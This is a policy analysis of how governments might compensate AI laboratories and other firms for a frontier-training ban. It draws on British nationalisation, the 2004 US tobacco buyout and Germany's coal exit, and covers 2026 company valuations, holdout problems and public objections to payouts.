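Britain's post-war government paid owners whether or not they agreed to nationalisation. Bank of England stockholders received £58 million of government bonds, which paid the same income as their old dividends. A tribunal valued the collieries at £164.66 million, and officials divided the sum among the owners. Railway shareholders received roughly £900 million in bonds, an amount based on the stock-market prices of their shares.

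Owners could not hold out for more once Parliament had set the formula, and paying in bonds meant the Treasury did not have to find the cash immediately. But many of the bonds paid only 3% a year and lost much of their real value as inflation and interest rates rose. The owners did not pursue long litigation, mainly because British courts could not overturn an Act of Parliament. An American firm would have more legal options, so it would probably demand better terms.

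The United States bought out its tobacco quotas in 2004. Since the 1930s, the quotas had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, and many owners rented theirs out. Congress ended the system and promised owners $7 per pound of quota and growers $3 per pound, in instalments over ten years. Someone who owned and farmed a 10,000-pound quota would get $100,000. The buyout cost about $10 billion, which tobacco companies paid through a levy.

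The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, and the quotas did not return. Many farmers had wanted the buyout because the government had been cutting their quotas for years. AI companies with fast-growing businesses would be less eager to be bought out. Unlike the tobacco buyout, which opened a market, a joint project would also close the market to the firms it excluded.

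Congress paid owners and growers separately because they had different losses. A joint project could also pay investors and employees separately, for example by compensating researchers who had counted on selling their shares.

### Germany's coal exit

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038. For plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, it negotiated compensation with the two main operators. RWE would receive €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, and in return both gave up legal claims over the exit, including international arbitration. The waiver mattered because LEAG had Czech owners, who might otherwise have brought a treaty claim, as Vattenfall had done over nuclear power.

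The European Commission doubted that the agreed payments were as low as they could be, and did not approve RWE's until December 2023. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years earlier than planned, without more compensation. The prospects for its plants had changed since the original deal, but the decision added to suspicions that Germany had offered too much.

Germany held auctions in which operators of most hard-coal plants could bid the amount they would accept to close. The first auction paid €317 million to close about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. The average price was about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum allowed bid of €165,000. Operators had a reason to accept early because the maximum fell in later auctions and the law allowed the government eventually to order closures without payment.

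An auction would work less well for frontier laboratories, because there are only a few of them and a government that wanted them all to stop could not accept only the cheapest offers. The falling payments would still be useful.

### What a buyout would cost in 2026

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 gave one of the leading laboratories a public market price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, $2.01 trillion when trading opened and $1.75 trillion at the close. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a much lower figure at nearly the same share price, probably because of a different share count. A compensation formula would have to specify the date and which shares to count.

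If a training ban removed 60% of the $1.75 trillion, as in the takings example, shareholders would lose $1.05 trillion. If they had a 20% chance of blocking the ban and would receive nothing if they failed, they should settle for about $210 billion, or about $52 billion if the chance were 5%. Legal costs would barely change either sum. The German coal and American tobacco payments together came to less than a tenth of the $210 billion.

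Governments would struggle to pay one company $210 billion in cash, but they might be able to afford it by paying in shares of the joint project. If investors valued the project at $5 trillion, $210 billion would be 4.2% of its stock, less than half of what Forethought would set aside for cooperating countries. But excluded firms would value the shares less if they thought a future government might abolish the project.

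A government might try to buy control of an AI lab for much less than the price of the whole company. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) describes two special Anthropic shares that carry almost no claim on its profits. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The government could control Anthropic by seizing both, without buying the shares that hold nearly all its value.

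Porcaro accepts that control is worth something and that judges might be sceptical of the plan. Ordinary shareholders would have a stronger case for compensation if the government used its control to stop training, destroying much of their investment. The government might therefore save money on the seizure but face their claim afterwards.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Some politicians want AI companies to pay the public. Bernie Sanders' bill would give the public half ownership of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies that reached that size later would also have to hand over stock, Newsday (2026) reported. The bill would therefore affect many firms that do no frontier training.

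*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, which would require about $350 billion annually. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

If the bill passed before a joint project began, the fund would receive half of any compensation paid to the companies' shareholders. A $210 billion settlement would then cost the public a net $105 billion. The fund would also bear half the losses from a training ban, so people expecting annual payments from the fund might join the companies in opposing the ban.

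OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a much smaller stake of 5%, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that the deal would probably need an Act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the deal looked like a publicity stunt. Sanders told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" about giving up half.

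In a September interview, President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said he "might" take stakes in them. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.

A government stake in a company could help protect it from exclusion. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and a ban cut the company's value by 60%, the government would lose almost $26 billion on paper. Officials would have a financial reason to give OpenAI the project's contract, even if another laboratory were safer.

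### Holdouts

Governments could buy out nearly every excluded firm and still lose in court to one that refused. Suppose ten firms would each accept no less than $2.7 billion, as in the earlier example, and any one of them could bring the lawsuit that might stop the ban. Paying nine of them that minimum would cost $24.3 billion, but the tenth could still sue with the same 20% chance of winning. It could therefore demand far more than $2.7 billion, which gives every firm a reason to hold out until the others have settled.

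A firm could also wait for others to pay for the lawsuit. If it expected to benefit from their victory without spending anything, the minimum payment it would accept would rise to $2.8 billion.

Governments could make each payment depend on acceptance by firms that together hold a large enough share of frontier computing. They could also promise early signers any better terms that later signers obtained. With ten firms, an extra $1 billion for one holdout would then cost $10 billion in total, so officials would have a strong reason to refuse. But if that holdout could still defeat the whole project in court, officials might have to pay the extra money anyway.

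With lobbying, each settlement can weaken the remaining opposition. If the largest political donor accepts a payment and stops funding the campaign, the other firms have less chance of blocking the project and will probably accept smaller offers. Governments might therefore approach the biggest donors first.

A settlement could require firms to drop lawsuits, but making them stop criticising the project would invite a free speech challenge. A company could therefore take its payment and still campaign to repeal the ban. If governments paid in instalments, they could at least stop paying a firm that illegally resumed training.

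The waiver must also cover people who could sue separately. For example, a Singaporean shareholder might keep its treaty claim after the laboratory had settled, and customers might still challenge the ban. Governments would need agreements with the largest investors as well as the companies, and would have to accept some risk that others would sue.

### Investment made to attract compensation

A generous promise of compensation could encourage companies to build the capacity that the project is meant to eliminate. If governments agreed to refund all spending on training clusters, a laboratory could buy $5 billion of chips knowing that taxpayers would cover the loss if a ban followed. Start-ups might also announce plans to train frontier models mainly to qualify for a payment.

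To prevent this, governments could compensate only investments made before they first seriously proposed the ban. They could also require firms to show that they had already trained a frontier model. Congress used a similar cut-off when it passed the tobacco buyout in 2004, basing payments on farmers' 2002 quotas.

Basing compensation on market prices is also difficult, because investors who expect a large payout will pay more for the shares, which then increases the payout. Using a price from before the proposal would avoid this, but fast-growing companies would object, as Britain's shipbuilders did. Governments could add interest and verified later spending on safety to that price, without paying for a last-minute expansion.

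### Public anger at payouts

Large payments to AI companies would be hard to defend to voters who distrust the companies' leaders. Sanders' bill would bar its fund from bailing out AI companies. Supporters of Ackerman's proposal to take the companies without payment would object to any compensation.

COMSAT met similar opposition even though the carriers paid for their shares. Several liberal senators called it a giveaway to AT&T, because taxpayers had helped to fund the technology. They delayed the bill with a filibuster until the Senate voted to end debate, which it had not done since 1927. In Germany, environmental groups objected to paying coal companies for plants that might have become unprofitable anyway.

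Governments could reduce this anger by making those who profit from the monopoly fund the compensation, as Congress did with tobacco companies. The project could pay excluded firms from what it earns by selling model access, and its contractor could contribute part of its fee. But customers might end up paying through higher prices, and start-ups would object if the project had promised them cheap access.

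### People who do not want to sell

The acceptance rule assumes that enough money can make up for what a person or firm loses. Many open-source developers want to study, change and share models without asking permission. Guaranteed access would let them send questions to the project's model, but not inspect its weights or run it on their own computers.

Companies such as Meta and Mistral could still settle, because they have shareholders and commercial interests. But nobody can agree to a settlement on behalf of the thousands of volunteers, academics and small companies that build on open-weight models. Paying Meta to settle might even anger them, since they would lose a major supplier of those models and get no replacement.

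The project could offer to publish older models after independent tests, fund university computing and let outside researchers inspect its newest models securely. This might satisfy researchers who mainly want to study capable AI. It would not satisfy people who believe that no government should control who may build such AI, and they might spend any money they received on further lawsuits.
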